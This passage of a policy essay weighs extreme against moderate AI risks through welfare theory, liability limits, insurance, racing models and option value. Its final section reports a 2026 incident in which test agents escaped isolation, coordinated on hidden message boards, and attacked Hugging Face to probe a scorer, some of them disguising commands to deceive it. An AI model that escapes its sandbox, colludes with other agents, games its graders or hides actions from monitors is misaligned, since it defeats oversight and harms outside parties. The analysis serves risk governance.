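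Stefánsson illustrates the conflict between fairness and avoiding catastrophe with a remote village that has two doctors, Ann and Bob, and would struggle to replace them. Under one policy, a coin toss decides which one of them dies. Under another, a coin toss decides whether both die or neither does. The second policy treats them more equally, since they share the same fate, but it could leave the village without a doctor. Similarly, it is fairer to give each doctor an independent 50 per cent risk of death than to make Ann's death certain, but then both might die.

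Rheinberger and Treich show how formal theories of social welfare handle such cases. Each person has a welfare of 1 if they live and 0 if they die. A utilitarian adds up expected welfare, gets 1 for both of the coin-toss policies, and is indifferent between them. The economist Marc Fleurbaey proposed a theory that instead converts each possible result into the level of welfare that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then averages those levels. Suppose the value of a person's welfare is its square root. If one doctor lives and one dies, the average of the square roots is 0.5, and squaring this gives a level of 0.25. With the shared coin toss, the level is 1 if both live and 0 if both die, which averages to 0.5, so the policy that might kill both doctors ranks higher under this theory.

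Other formulas favour the policy under which one doctor is sure to survive. But with any formula that is sensitive to catastrophe in this way, the welfare of people whom a policy does not affect can change whether the policy is worthwhile, which many theorists find hard to accept. A simpler reason to keep one doctor alive is that the village needs one, and a utilitarian can include this by counting the patients who would die without a doctor.

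Any rule that gives extra weight to catastrophes is also hard to apply. The usual definition of catastrophe aversion compares risks with the same expected number of deaths, so it requires a precise probability for each. Stefánsson thinks nobody has one for human extinction through AI. Experts may offer a number, but they would readily admit that it is a guess. A regulator could therefore decide to be strongly averse to catastrophes and still not know how far down to rank an AI developer's plans.

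## Do markets protect people less against extreme risks than against moderate ones?

Another of Dafoe's reasons for studying risks before opportunities is that markets are often less likely to address risks. Companies usually look for profitable uses of AI without prompting from researchers, but they have less reason to prevent harm to strangers. This argument supports putting extreme risks before moderate ones only if markets neglect extreme risks more. Some causes of neglect apply to harms of any size, while others get stronger as the harm grows.

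### Why markets neglect harms of any size

The legal scholar Noam Kolt, in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, describes how the harm from an AI product can fall on people who never bought it. In his example, a programmer uses an AI tool to write code that contains a security flaw. The software's users suffer most, but they may be unable to trace the flaw to the tool's maker, and the programmer may be liable for failing to check the code. Programmers who can't judge how secure the code is also won't pay more for a safer tool. The expert survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also found that the people most exposed to AI risks were not those most responsible for them.

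Safety research is also a public good, because competitors can use its results without paying for them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that AI developers do too little of it because the costs come early and many of the benefits go to rivals. This argument applies equally to research on reducing bias and research on keeping superhuman systems under control.

Trout also classifies accidents by who gets hurt. The table lists his examples for AI. "Large" means more than $100 million, far below most definitions of an extreme risk.

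| | Harm to customers | Harm to strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user follows a model's bad advice | A model reproduces someone's copyrighted work |
| Large and rare | A coding agent's bug shuts down a major technology platform | A model under test copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes |

Customers who fear an accident can buy from someone else, so developers have a commercial reason to protect them. People who aren't customers have no such influence, and Trout concludes that markets do least to prevent large accidents that hurt them. Most extreme risks involve such accidents, though voice-cloning fraud and biased hiring also hurt people who aren't customers.

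### A company cannot lose more than it owns

Limited assets are a cause of neglect that does grow with the harm. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that a company treats any liability above its assets as if it were equal to its assets. Suppose a company worth $10 billion creates both of these risks:

| | Moderate harm | Extreme harm |
|---|---|---|
| Size | $10 million | $1 trillion |
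| Probability | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected harm | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Most the company can pay | $10 million | $10 billion |
| Company's expected liability | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Share of expected harm the company bears | 100% | 1% |

The extreme risk is a hundred times worse for the public, but the company has the same financial reason to prevent each.

In Shavell's model, a company spends x on precautions, which lower the probability of an accident, p(x). If the accident does harm L, the best level of spending for society minimises

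x + p(x)L

A company with assets y, smaller than L, instead minimises

x + p(x)y

Suppose the trillion-dollar disaster starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and each $1 million of precautions halves it. It would be best for society if the company spent about $9.4 million, which would lower the probability to about 1 in 690,000. The company would spend only $2.8 million, which would lower it to 1 in 6,900. This would save the company $6.6 million but leave about $143 million more expected harm, almost all of it to others.

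This calculation assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law required. Shavell finds that this gives companies a stronger incentive to take care, because they avoid liability by meeting the standard. If courts required $9.4 million of precautions in the example, a company would comply if it had at least about $370 billion in assets, well short of $1 trillion. A company with $10 billion would still find it cheaper to ignore the standard. Courts would also have to know the right standard for a technology that had never caused such an accident.

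Owners also lose future profits if their company fails. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which the prospect of this loss can make a company more careful than society needs, if liability is the main threat to its survival. If the main threat is poor profits, the company cuts precautions even further. A start-up that is running out of money fits the second case better.

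Many AI developers are large enough to pay for serious accidents. Trout asks which of them could pay $20 billion, roughly the most any company can insure. Based on 2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay that much, while start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to pay by raising more money from investors. Trout therefore does not consider limited assets the main problem for the largest developers, at least for harms insurers could cover.

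That conclusion does not extend to mass death. The US Department of Transportation valued a life at $11.8 million for 2021, so a million deaths would be a loss of $11.8 trillion. Trout puts the net assets of the four largest companies in the hundreds of billions of dollars each, so none of them could pay a tenth of this. Liability alone therefore cannot make any developer take full account of an extreme risk.

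### Why insurers avoid the largest losses

Insurance could correct the problem by charging companies for expected harm in advance, but companies with limited assets have little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 could cause $100,000 of harm. If that person bought full cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses they wouldn't have to bear without insurance.

Insurers also have reason to avoid extreme risks, because losses that happen together require much larger reserves. Suppose 10,000 businesses use AI systems, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $1 million. If the failures are independent, an insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will very rarely face more than 130. If every business relies on the same model and the failures all happen together, the insurer faces a 1 per cent chance each year of 10,000 claims. The average cost is $100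 million a year in both cases, but the insurer needs $10 billion in reserve to cover the second. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, warn that shared AI components could cause failures to spread across industries.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) adapts Berliner's 1982 criteria for insurable risks, which include losses that occur at random, a limit on the largest possible loss, and a premium both sides can accept. Many moderate AI risks could meet these criteria, but the loss from extinction has no limit that insurers could cover. Even a $1 trillion loss would use up about nine-tenths of Trout's estimate of the surplus held by all American property and casualty insurers. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive 199 years out of 200, so a 1 in 100,000 disaster is far rarer than those they have to plan for.

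Rare disasters also give people few chances to learn. After repeated accidents, customers know which products to avoid, courts know which precautions work, and insurers can set premiums from the accident record. Trout cites evidence that people tend to underinsure against rare, severe losses, and that managers often stay in a post for only a few years, too short for most of them to see such an event. Competition can also favour overconfident developers, because those that most underestimate the danger may invest the most.

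Insurers began to reconsider covering AI in 2025. According to Trout, brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most of the AI harms seen so far, although few policies mentioned AI. But more insurers were adding exclusions, and Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, planned new ones for generative AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers as poised to exclude some or all uses of AI at the next renewal because they found the risks too varied and obscure to price. Trout's *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) reports that by January 2026 some major insurers were starting to exclude AI risks, while specialists and start-ups were moving in to cover them.

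This retreat mostly affects moderate harms. Catastrophic harms were already barely covered, because ordinary policies excluded warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and limited the payment for each claim. Insurers can learn to price common AI failures as claims accumulate, as they have begun to do with cyberattacks, but they cannot learn to price global catastrophes this way because they cannot wait for a series of them.

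### Racing to be first

Competition can make developers careless even when a disaster would hurt them as much as anyone. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model teams that compete to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each of n teams has a capability, c, which chance sets between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than risk-taking.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
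3. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of disaster, at an expected cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

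s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, every team chooses total safety. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 2.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer unless the risk is already zero. Having fewer teams usually makes it safer too, although extra teams can help when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Information about rivals' capabilities raises the risk because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. Public tests that rank AI models could therefore increase the risk, although they may also help regulators.

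The model shows how a race can endanger everyone, but it does not compare extreme risks with moderate ones, because the only accident it includes is a disaster that destroys the winner's prize. If the winner could keep most of the prize after an accident, teams would have even less reason to be careful, so races should produce many moderate harms too. Moderate harms differ in that the winner can repair a faulty product later.

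Whether real developers are in such a race depends on what they stand to gain. Dasdan (2026) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that AI development is a coordination failure if each developer does better by pressing ahead, whatever the others do, while all would do better if all held back. A developer convinced that the race would kill its own staff and owners might not gain from pressing ahead. Dasdan also shows that repeated dealings can sustain cooperation under certain conditions, but developers could not deal with each other again after a disaster that nobody survives.

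### Making developers pay before a catastrophe

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. Courts cannot collect damages after extinction, so Weil proposes collecting them earlier. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* describes two further obstacles in current American law. Victims have to prove negligence, and the law greatly limits punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. Weil would hold developers strictly liable, even without negligence. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares this to how the law already treats people who blast dynamite or keep tigers. Courts could then add punitive damages after a smaller accident to reflect the catastrophe that the developer had risked.

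Because the $10 billion company could not pay for all the harm from a trillion-dollar disaster, its expected liability falls $9.9 million short of the expected harm. If the 1 per cent accident has similar causes, a court could add $990 million in punitive damages to the $10 million in compensation. The company could afford that award, and its expected liability would then equal the total expected harm from both risks.

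But a developer might prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil accepts this in a discussion of the proposal, and would base the damages mainly on accidents whose prevention also reduces the larger risk. Trout (2024) objects in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that such accidents may be hard to find, that courts' estimates would be inconsistent, and that the awards might violate the constitutional right to due process. Trout adds that a developer might decide good lawyers are a safer investment than safety research.

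In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout instead proposes rules modelled on those for nuclear power. The developer alone would be liable for AI catastrophes and near misses, whether or not it was negligent, up to a fixed limit. It would have to carry insurance for much more than it could pay from its own funds. The limit keeps the risk insurable, and Trout doubts that raising it far above $200 billion would make developers more careful.

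Trout expects the insurers to act partly as regulators, as they do in the nuclear industry, where their engineers inspect power plants. The nuclear industry's own safety institute once got a utility's two top executives removed by taking its ignored warnings to the utility's board and the national regulator. Trout now works for a company that insures AI, which did not finance this research.

Compulsory insurance can also make the insured less careful. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that it tends to do so when insurers cannot observe precautions, and to improve care when they can. An engineer can inspect a reactor's cooling system, but it is much harder to check whether an AI model that behaves well in tests would do so elsewhere. The nuclear precedent may therefore be weakest for the risk of losing control of AI.

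Nuclear insurance also leaves the largest losses to the state. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how the American Price-Anderson Act divides the losses from an accident: insurers cover about the first $500 million, nuclear companies jointly cover about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. With the same limits for AI, private companies would pay less than 1.4 per cent of a $1 trillion loss. The paper recommends a similar structure for AI catastrophes, in which the government could require security measures and charge premiums in return for its backing. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what would count as an AI incident and how much cover each kind should have.

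For risks beyond any insurer's means, Trout proposes a compulsory government scheme that charges developers a fee for each large training run. A survey of experts, including the developers, would set the fee. To encourage honesty, the survey would reward answers that prove more common than the respondents predicted. Part of the money could pay for safety research. Governments could not cover the losses from extinction either, so for that risk the scheme would work as a tax on risky training rather than as insurance. It would be useful only if the fee reflected the real risk.

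### How markets can reward safety

Tomei and colleagues expect more from markets, though they do not claim that markets alone can protect society. Businesses hesitate to adopt AI because they are unsure how it might fail, which gives developers a reason to prove that their products are safe. Independent auditors can certify those products, large customers can set conditions for buying them, and investors can examine the risks before investing. Insurers can also change behaviour. When premiums rose for commercial buildings in disaster-prone areas, owners made improvements such as new roofs.

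Investors in financial markets could also cover some losses that are too large for insurers. With a catastrophe bond, investors earn interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Tomei and colleagues suggest that large AI incidents might create a market for such bonds. The bonds would spread the cost of a severe cyberattack more widely, but they could not pay out after a collapse that destroyed the financial system.

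Their formula for an investment's value shows where these mechanisms are likely to work:

risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λσ(X)

E(X) is the investor's expected return, σ(X) is how much the return could vary, and λ is how much the investor dislikes that variation. Harm to other people enters the formula only if it is likely to cost the investor money. Investors and customers therefore press companies hardest to prevent failures that would hurt them in particular, such as an unreliable AI agent in their business, and press less about dangers they share with everyone else.

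Reputation has a similar limit. Trout expects that an AI accident like the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant could damage the whole industry. Every developer would have a reason to avoid such an accident, but each would consider only its own share of the damage.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 suggests that a leading developer will sometimes give up revenue for safety. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*).

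These decisions are better evidence of how markets handle moderate risks than of how they handle extreme ones. The shelved model reportedly deceived people more and had trouble staying within its permitted tasks. Customers dislike both faults, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold it back. The delay was also short, since the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A harder test would be whether a company held back a model that customers wanted, that rivals were about to match, and that endangered only people other than its customers.

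The heads of AI companies do not seem to think voluntary restraint is enough. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law requiring risk assessments and outside testing. The government could block risky training, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. The Axios article *AI leaders beg* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed the September call. A company has reason to ask for such rules if it would accept a delay only when its rivals had to as well. But large companies can also gain from rules that smaller ones cannot afford to follow, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture".

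California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over an attack that the company's agents made in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. If the state proves its case, it will have shown that commercial incentives did not lead OpenAI to take reasonable precautions. The suit is also an example of the law working as it should for a limited harm, because the victim is known and the defendant can still pay.

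### Moderate harms that nobody pays for

A company that can afford to compensate all its victims may still not have to. Suppose a biased screening tool costs 100,000 job applicants an average of $1,000 each, or $100 million in total. If only one in a hundred finds out and wins compensation, the company pays $1 million, or 1 per cent of the harm. That is the same share as the $10 billion company pays in the trillion-dollar disaster.

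Victims of diffuse harms often go uncompensated. People who lose a little privacy may not notice, or may find that suing would cost far more than they could win. Kolt points out that victims who each lose little struggle to act together, even when their total loss is large. In the example of insecure code, the tool's maker might escape responsibility because nobody could show which tool had produced the flaw.

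Markets can therefore fail to price a moderate harm and still price a large one. Airlines, for example, carry insurance for crashes that kill hundreds of passengers, and they lose customers after such crashes. Whether a harm costs a thousand dollars or a hundred million may matter less than whether victims can identify the cause, prove it and afford to sue.

The size of the harm matters more when choosing a remedy. A government can make companies pay for discrimination by requiring audits, letting victims sue as a group or giving a regulator the power to fine. No court procedure can collect $1 trillion from a company with $10 billion, so for extreme risks governments have to act before the harm, through safety rules, fees or penalties for smaller accidents. This is a good reason to study prevention for extreme risks, but it doesn't settle whether a researcher would do more good by designing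 those measures or by improving the enforcement of laws against discrimination.

### When governments do no better

Governments cannot credibly promise to let a vital industry collapse or to abandon the victims of a disaster, so companies may expect a rescue and take more risks. This effect is strongest for the largest losses. Governments also struggle to charge for this protection. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the fee for government cover depended on a reactor's maximum power, so an operator could not lower it by running the plant more safely. Trout cites evidence that the American terrorism insurance programme, which charges roughly flat rates and only after an attack, made insurers less careful than similar programmes abroad.

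Legislators may overlook the same risks as companies. Kolt found that early American and European proposals for regulating AI mainly addressed immediate harms and left gaps in covering catastrophic ones. Several American states have since moved to address catastrophic AI risks in law, so this neglect is not inevitable.

National borders limit a government's incentives much as limited assets limit a company's. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's population. If an AI catastrophe killed people everywhere at the same rate, a government that counted only American deaths would leave out about 96 per cent of the total. It might still find precautions worthwhile, as Shulman and Thornley calculated, but it would take fewer than the world needs, and it might fear that stricter rules would help a rival country win the AI race. By contrast, the victims of a biased hiring tool mostly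 live in the country where employers use it, and they can vote there.

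## Why not wait for clearer evidence before acting on extreme risks?

A government can have good reasons to prevent an AI catastrophe and still want better evidence before it acts. Dafoe's remaining reason for studying risks before opportunities is that risks are often "more time-sensitive to anticipate". Someone who misses an opportunity this year can often take it next year, but someone who fails to prevent a harm may not get another chance. The argument favours extreme risks over moderate ones if three things are truer of extreme risks:

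1. Nobody can reverse the harm. Extinction is the clearest case, but people who lost control of a superhuman AI system might also be unable to regain it.
2. Protection takes years to build. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, point out that governments need years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design lawful powers. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, consider even two decades little time to create global institutions for AI.
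3. The first clear evidence may be the disaster itself, as Shah and colleagues argued about severe risks.

If all three hold, a government that waits for clear evidence will start too late. If any of them fails, waiting is much safer.

Moderate harms can usually be corrected afterwards. Brauner and Chan describe how the Dutch tax authority used AI-generated risk profiles, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, and pushed them into poverty by demanding repayment. Officials who discover such an error can withdraw the system, return the money, and use what they learned to protect other people, although they can't undo the years the families spent in debt.

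### The value of keeping a choice open

Waiting has a benefit that economists call option value. Someone who keeps a choice open can make it later, with better information. Suppose a precaution costs 2 now. The danger it would prevent is real with a probability of 10 per cent, and would cost 100. If society waits, it will learn whether the danger is real, and will pay for the precaution only if it is. But a real danger may strike first, with probability p. The expected costs are:

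- Acting now: 2
- Waiting: 0.1 × [100p + 2(1 − p)], or 0.2 + 9.8p

Waiting leads to a smaller loss than acting only if p is below about 18 per cent. At 5 per cent, the loss from waiting is 0.69, about a third of the loss from acting. At 50 per cent, it rises to 5.1, more than twice the loss from acting. The threshold also depends on how likely the danger is to be real.

| Probability that the danger is real | Waiting is cheaper if the chance that harm strikes first is below |
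|---|---|
| 2% | 100% |
| 5% | 39% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 25% | 6% |
| 50% | 2% |

The threshold stays at 18 per cent if the harm and the precaution's cost change in proportion, even if both are a thousand times smaller. It does depend on whether the harm can be reversed. Suppose society could stop a real danger by paying for the precaution after a tenth of the damage was done. The expected cost of waiting would then be at most 0.1 × (10 + 2), or 1.2. That is less than the cost of acting now, even if the harm were certain to strike before the evidence arrived.

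Strictly speaking, this argument supports putting irreversible harms before reversible ones. Extinction is irreversible, but so are some moderate harms. For example, deleting a fake intimate image from a website doesn't remove the copies that strangers have saved.

The same reasoning can favour waiting if the precaution is hard to undo. Suppose the precaution is a law that nobody manages to repeal, and it leads to a further loss of 5 in benefits if the danger turns out not to be real. The expected loss from acting now is then 2 + 0.9 × 5, or 6.5, which is greater than the expected loss from waiting unless p is above 64 per cent. Early action is therefore easiest to justify when a government can reverse it later. A government can repeal a reporting rule quickly, but it may be unable to rebuild an industry whose engineers have moved abroad.

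The example also assumes that waiting reveals the truth. If the evidence stays ambiguous, society runs the risk and learns nothing in return.

### The Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma

David Collingridge described a general form of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, so much of the economy depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Scholars now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

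The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) describes a related "evidence dilemma". AI systems quickly become more capable, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who wait for strong evidence may act too late, but those who act on weak evidence may choose the wrong measures.

Collingridge's dilemma comes from society's growing dependence on a technology, so it can arise even if the technology develops slowly. The evidence dilemma arises because AI develops faster than research on its risks, so it would ease if the research caught up or AI development slowed. Neither is an argument for acting early, since both acting early and waiting have drawbacks. Both dilemmas also apply to moderate harms. For example, an employer that has rebuilt its hiring around a screening tool may resist giving it up, even after researchers show that the tool is biased.

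### A model in which caution means slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, work out how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may prove harmful. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. A disaster may be coming, in which the new technology starts to do damage in every sector that uses it and some of those sectors can't switch back. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming.

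In the version the economists use for their numerical example, a sector should switch when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output the sector gains now, where Q_N is output with the new technology and Q_O is output with the old one. The right side is the expected loss. It is the product of the probability that a disaster is coming (μ), the yearly rate at which it would then arrive (λ), the chance that the sector could not switch back (η), and what a trapped sector would lose. That loss is the output it could have had from the old technology, plus the damage from the new technology minus that technology's output. Damage is δ times the new technology's output. Dividing by the discount rate (ρ) minus a growth rate (g_O or g_N) turns a growing yearly amount into its value today.

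In the example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20 per cent. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. The table applies the rule to these figures for a new technology that grows either 0.6 or 1.8 percentage points a year faster than the old one.

| Years without a disaster | Probability that one is still in store | Sectors that should have switched, slower technology | Sectors that should have switched, faster technology |
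|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

In the model, society should adopt the faster-growing technology more slowly after the first couple of decades, even though it offers larger benefits. The model is based on the assumption that a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster growth makes being trapped more harmful. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, and a short delay reduces those benefits relatively little.

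The result depends on the damage being large. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that the right inputs are hugely uncertain, so 40 or 60 years is an illustration rather than a recommendation.

The model's disasters also include harms short of extinction, such as mass unemployment, cyberattacks and disinformation that harms democracy. The economists' example of something irreversible is the use of chatbots in secondary schools, which may be impossible to roll back even if it harms learning. The model therefore supports caution about any large harm that would be hard to reverse, including some that society could survive.

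It also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not they use the technology. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) shows that the conclusion can change if people learn mainly from use. Delay then postpones the evidence as well as the benefits, so society should generally adopt AI faster, especially if it can reverse course. Economic Policy's summary of this work, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use.

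These two results can both be right about different harms. A school can try a chatbot for a year, compare exam scores and stop if they fall. Nobody should run a similar trial to see whether a superhuman system would escape control permanently. The disagreement therefore gives some support to treating extreme risks differently, provided that the danger does not appear first in weaker systems.

In other work, Gans finds that tools used after harm occurs, particularly liability, do better than advance restrictions in many situations. This supports correcting harms later, but the argument is much stronger for moderate harms than for extreme ones, because no court can collect more than a company owns.

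### What can go wrong with early rules

Winter and Bullock give examples of lawmakers misjudging where a technology was heading. In 1992 the US Congress passed a law on home audio recording, but personal computers soon made the law largely obsolete. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind it. SB 1047 would not have covered DeepSeek's model, and the legislature would have needed to pass a new bill to change the threshold.

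The Collingridge dilemma applies to regulation as well as to technology. A bad rule can last because companies adapt to it and officials build careers around enforcing it, which makes it hard to change.

Delaying a technology can also cause deaths. Winter and Bullock argue that excessive regulation of nuclear power probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths, because it kept dirtier sources of energy in use. AI might help prevent a pandemic or a war, in which case slowing it down would increase some extreme risks. If democracies restrict AI research while authoritarian states continue theirs, the restrictions may not make the world safer.

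These objections are strong against detailed restrictions on a technology that nobody yet understands, but much weaker against research, which was the subject of Dafoe's agenda. A study of how to verify an international treaty does not force anyone to sign one, and a foundation can stop funding it at any time. The main danger of early research is that it will be wasted. Someone who spent 2018 designing rules for systems that nobody built could have spent the year working on an existing harm.

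Winter and Bullock propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and build the capacity to regulate later. Governments would hire people who can test models, protect whistleblowers, and require AI companies to report on their models. These measures would help with many possible dangers, so governments would not have to predict which one will arise. The measures would mainly cost taxpayers money rather than slow innovation.

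The essay goes too far when it says governments should spend an "almost unlimited" amount on this. It argues that the stakes are comparable to the Industrial Revolution, so even a 5 per cent chance of some positive effect would justify the cost a thousand times over. But a measure can concern something enormously important and still barely improve the outcome.

### Rules that take effect only when a capability appears

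A conditional commitment specifies in advance what a company or government will do if AI reaches a certain capability. A developer might promise to stop releasing a model's full data to the public if tests show that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio and colleagues, recommends that companies make such "if-then" commitments until regulations are complete. It also recommends that governments adopt policies with strict requirements that take effect automatically if AI advances quickly and relax if progress slows.

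People who disagree about the future can still agree on a conditional rule. A sceptic who thinks AI will never be able to help make weapons should expect the rule to cost almost nothing. In the earlier example, a perfect conditional rule would cost 2 only in the one case in ten where the danger was real, so its average cost would be 0.2.

Real rules will do worse because the trigger may fail. Bengio and colleagues warn that current tests can sometimes show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one. A model may fail a test and then succeed in a slightly different setting, or after someone improves it. They therefore recommend large safety margins, with the trigger set well below the level of real danger. That makes false alarms more likely, so the sceptic would have to accept the rules' burdens more often.

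The required response must also be ready when the trigger is reached. A rule requiring developers to protect a dangerous model from foreign intelligence services is useless if nobody knows how. Conditional commitments can postpone the most expensive restrictions, but someone still has to do the research, write the tests and train the inspectors beforehand. Competition also makes these commitments harder to keep, since a developer that honours its commitment alone may fall behind.

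### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had reduced their safeguards for the test, and each AI agent was supposed to work alone without internet access. But many agents found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 took part in the attack. Two of the investigators work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research.

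Many of the agents had impossible tasks. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they predicted in their written reasoning that the automated scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the scorer did not include the check the agents were trying to evade.

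The incident is a useful test of whether smaller failures give warning of larger ones, because there were several signs before the attack:

- On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file.
- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff on call traced it to the agents but decided not to stop the test, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports.
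- On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the internal software store they were using to communicate. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing. The managers handling the problem did not know how significant the message board was.
- By 8 July, the agents had set up a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face over the following days.

Hugging Face detected the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 20 July, a day after a security alert, OpenAI linked the attack to its models.

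The incident weakens the claim that the first clear evidence of lost control must be a catastrophe. Agents cooperated to attack another company without being directed to, and the damage was limited enough to repair. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", paused some of its training, and now monitors models' written reasoning in many more tests. Staff must stop any activity that triggers the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. With the benefit of hindsight, OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

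But a warning helps only if someone recognises it and has the authority to act. OpenAI did not use the six weeks or so between its staff's first observations and the attack. An outside regulator would probably have taken longer, since it would have relied on the company to report the signs. Understanding an incident also takes time. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. It would have to establish, among other things, whether particular training had caused the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work.

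Future warnings may also be harder to spot. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators examined, agents disguised some of their commands to deceive the automated scorer. The same methods could mislead a human reader. Cotra's personal view, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), is that agents could easily have hidden more from people if they had tried, and that this might be the last clear warning. Cotra also thinks that agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company within six months. This is a forecast, and the investigation covered only one week of activity, but the possibility is a reason to build monitoring while misbehaviour is relatively easy to see.

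We can't infer much from this about other extreme risks. A failed attempt might alert the authorities before an engineered pandemic, or the pandemic might be the first sign that anyone had tried.

### Faster progress leaves less time to prepare

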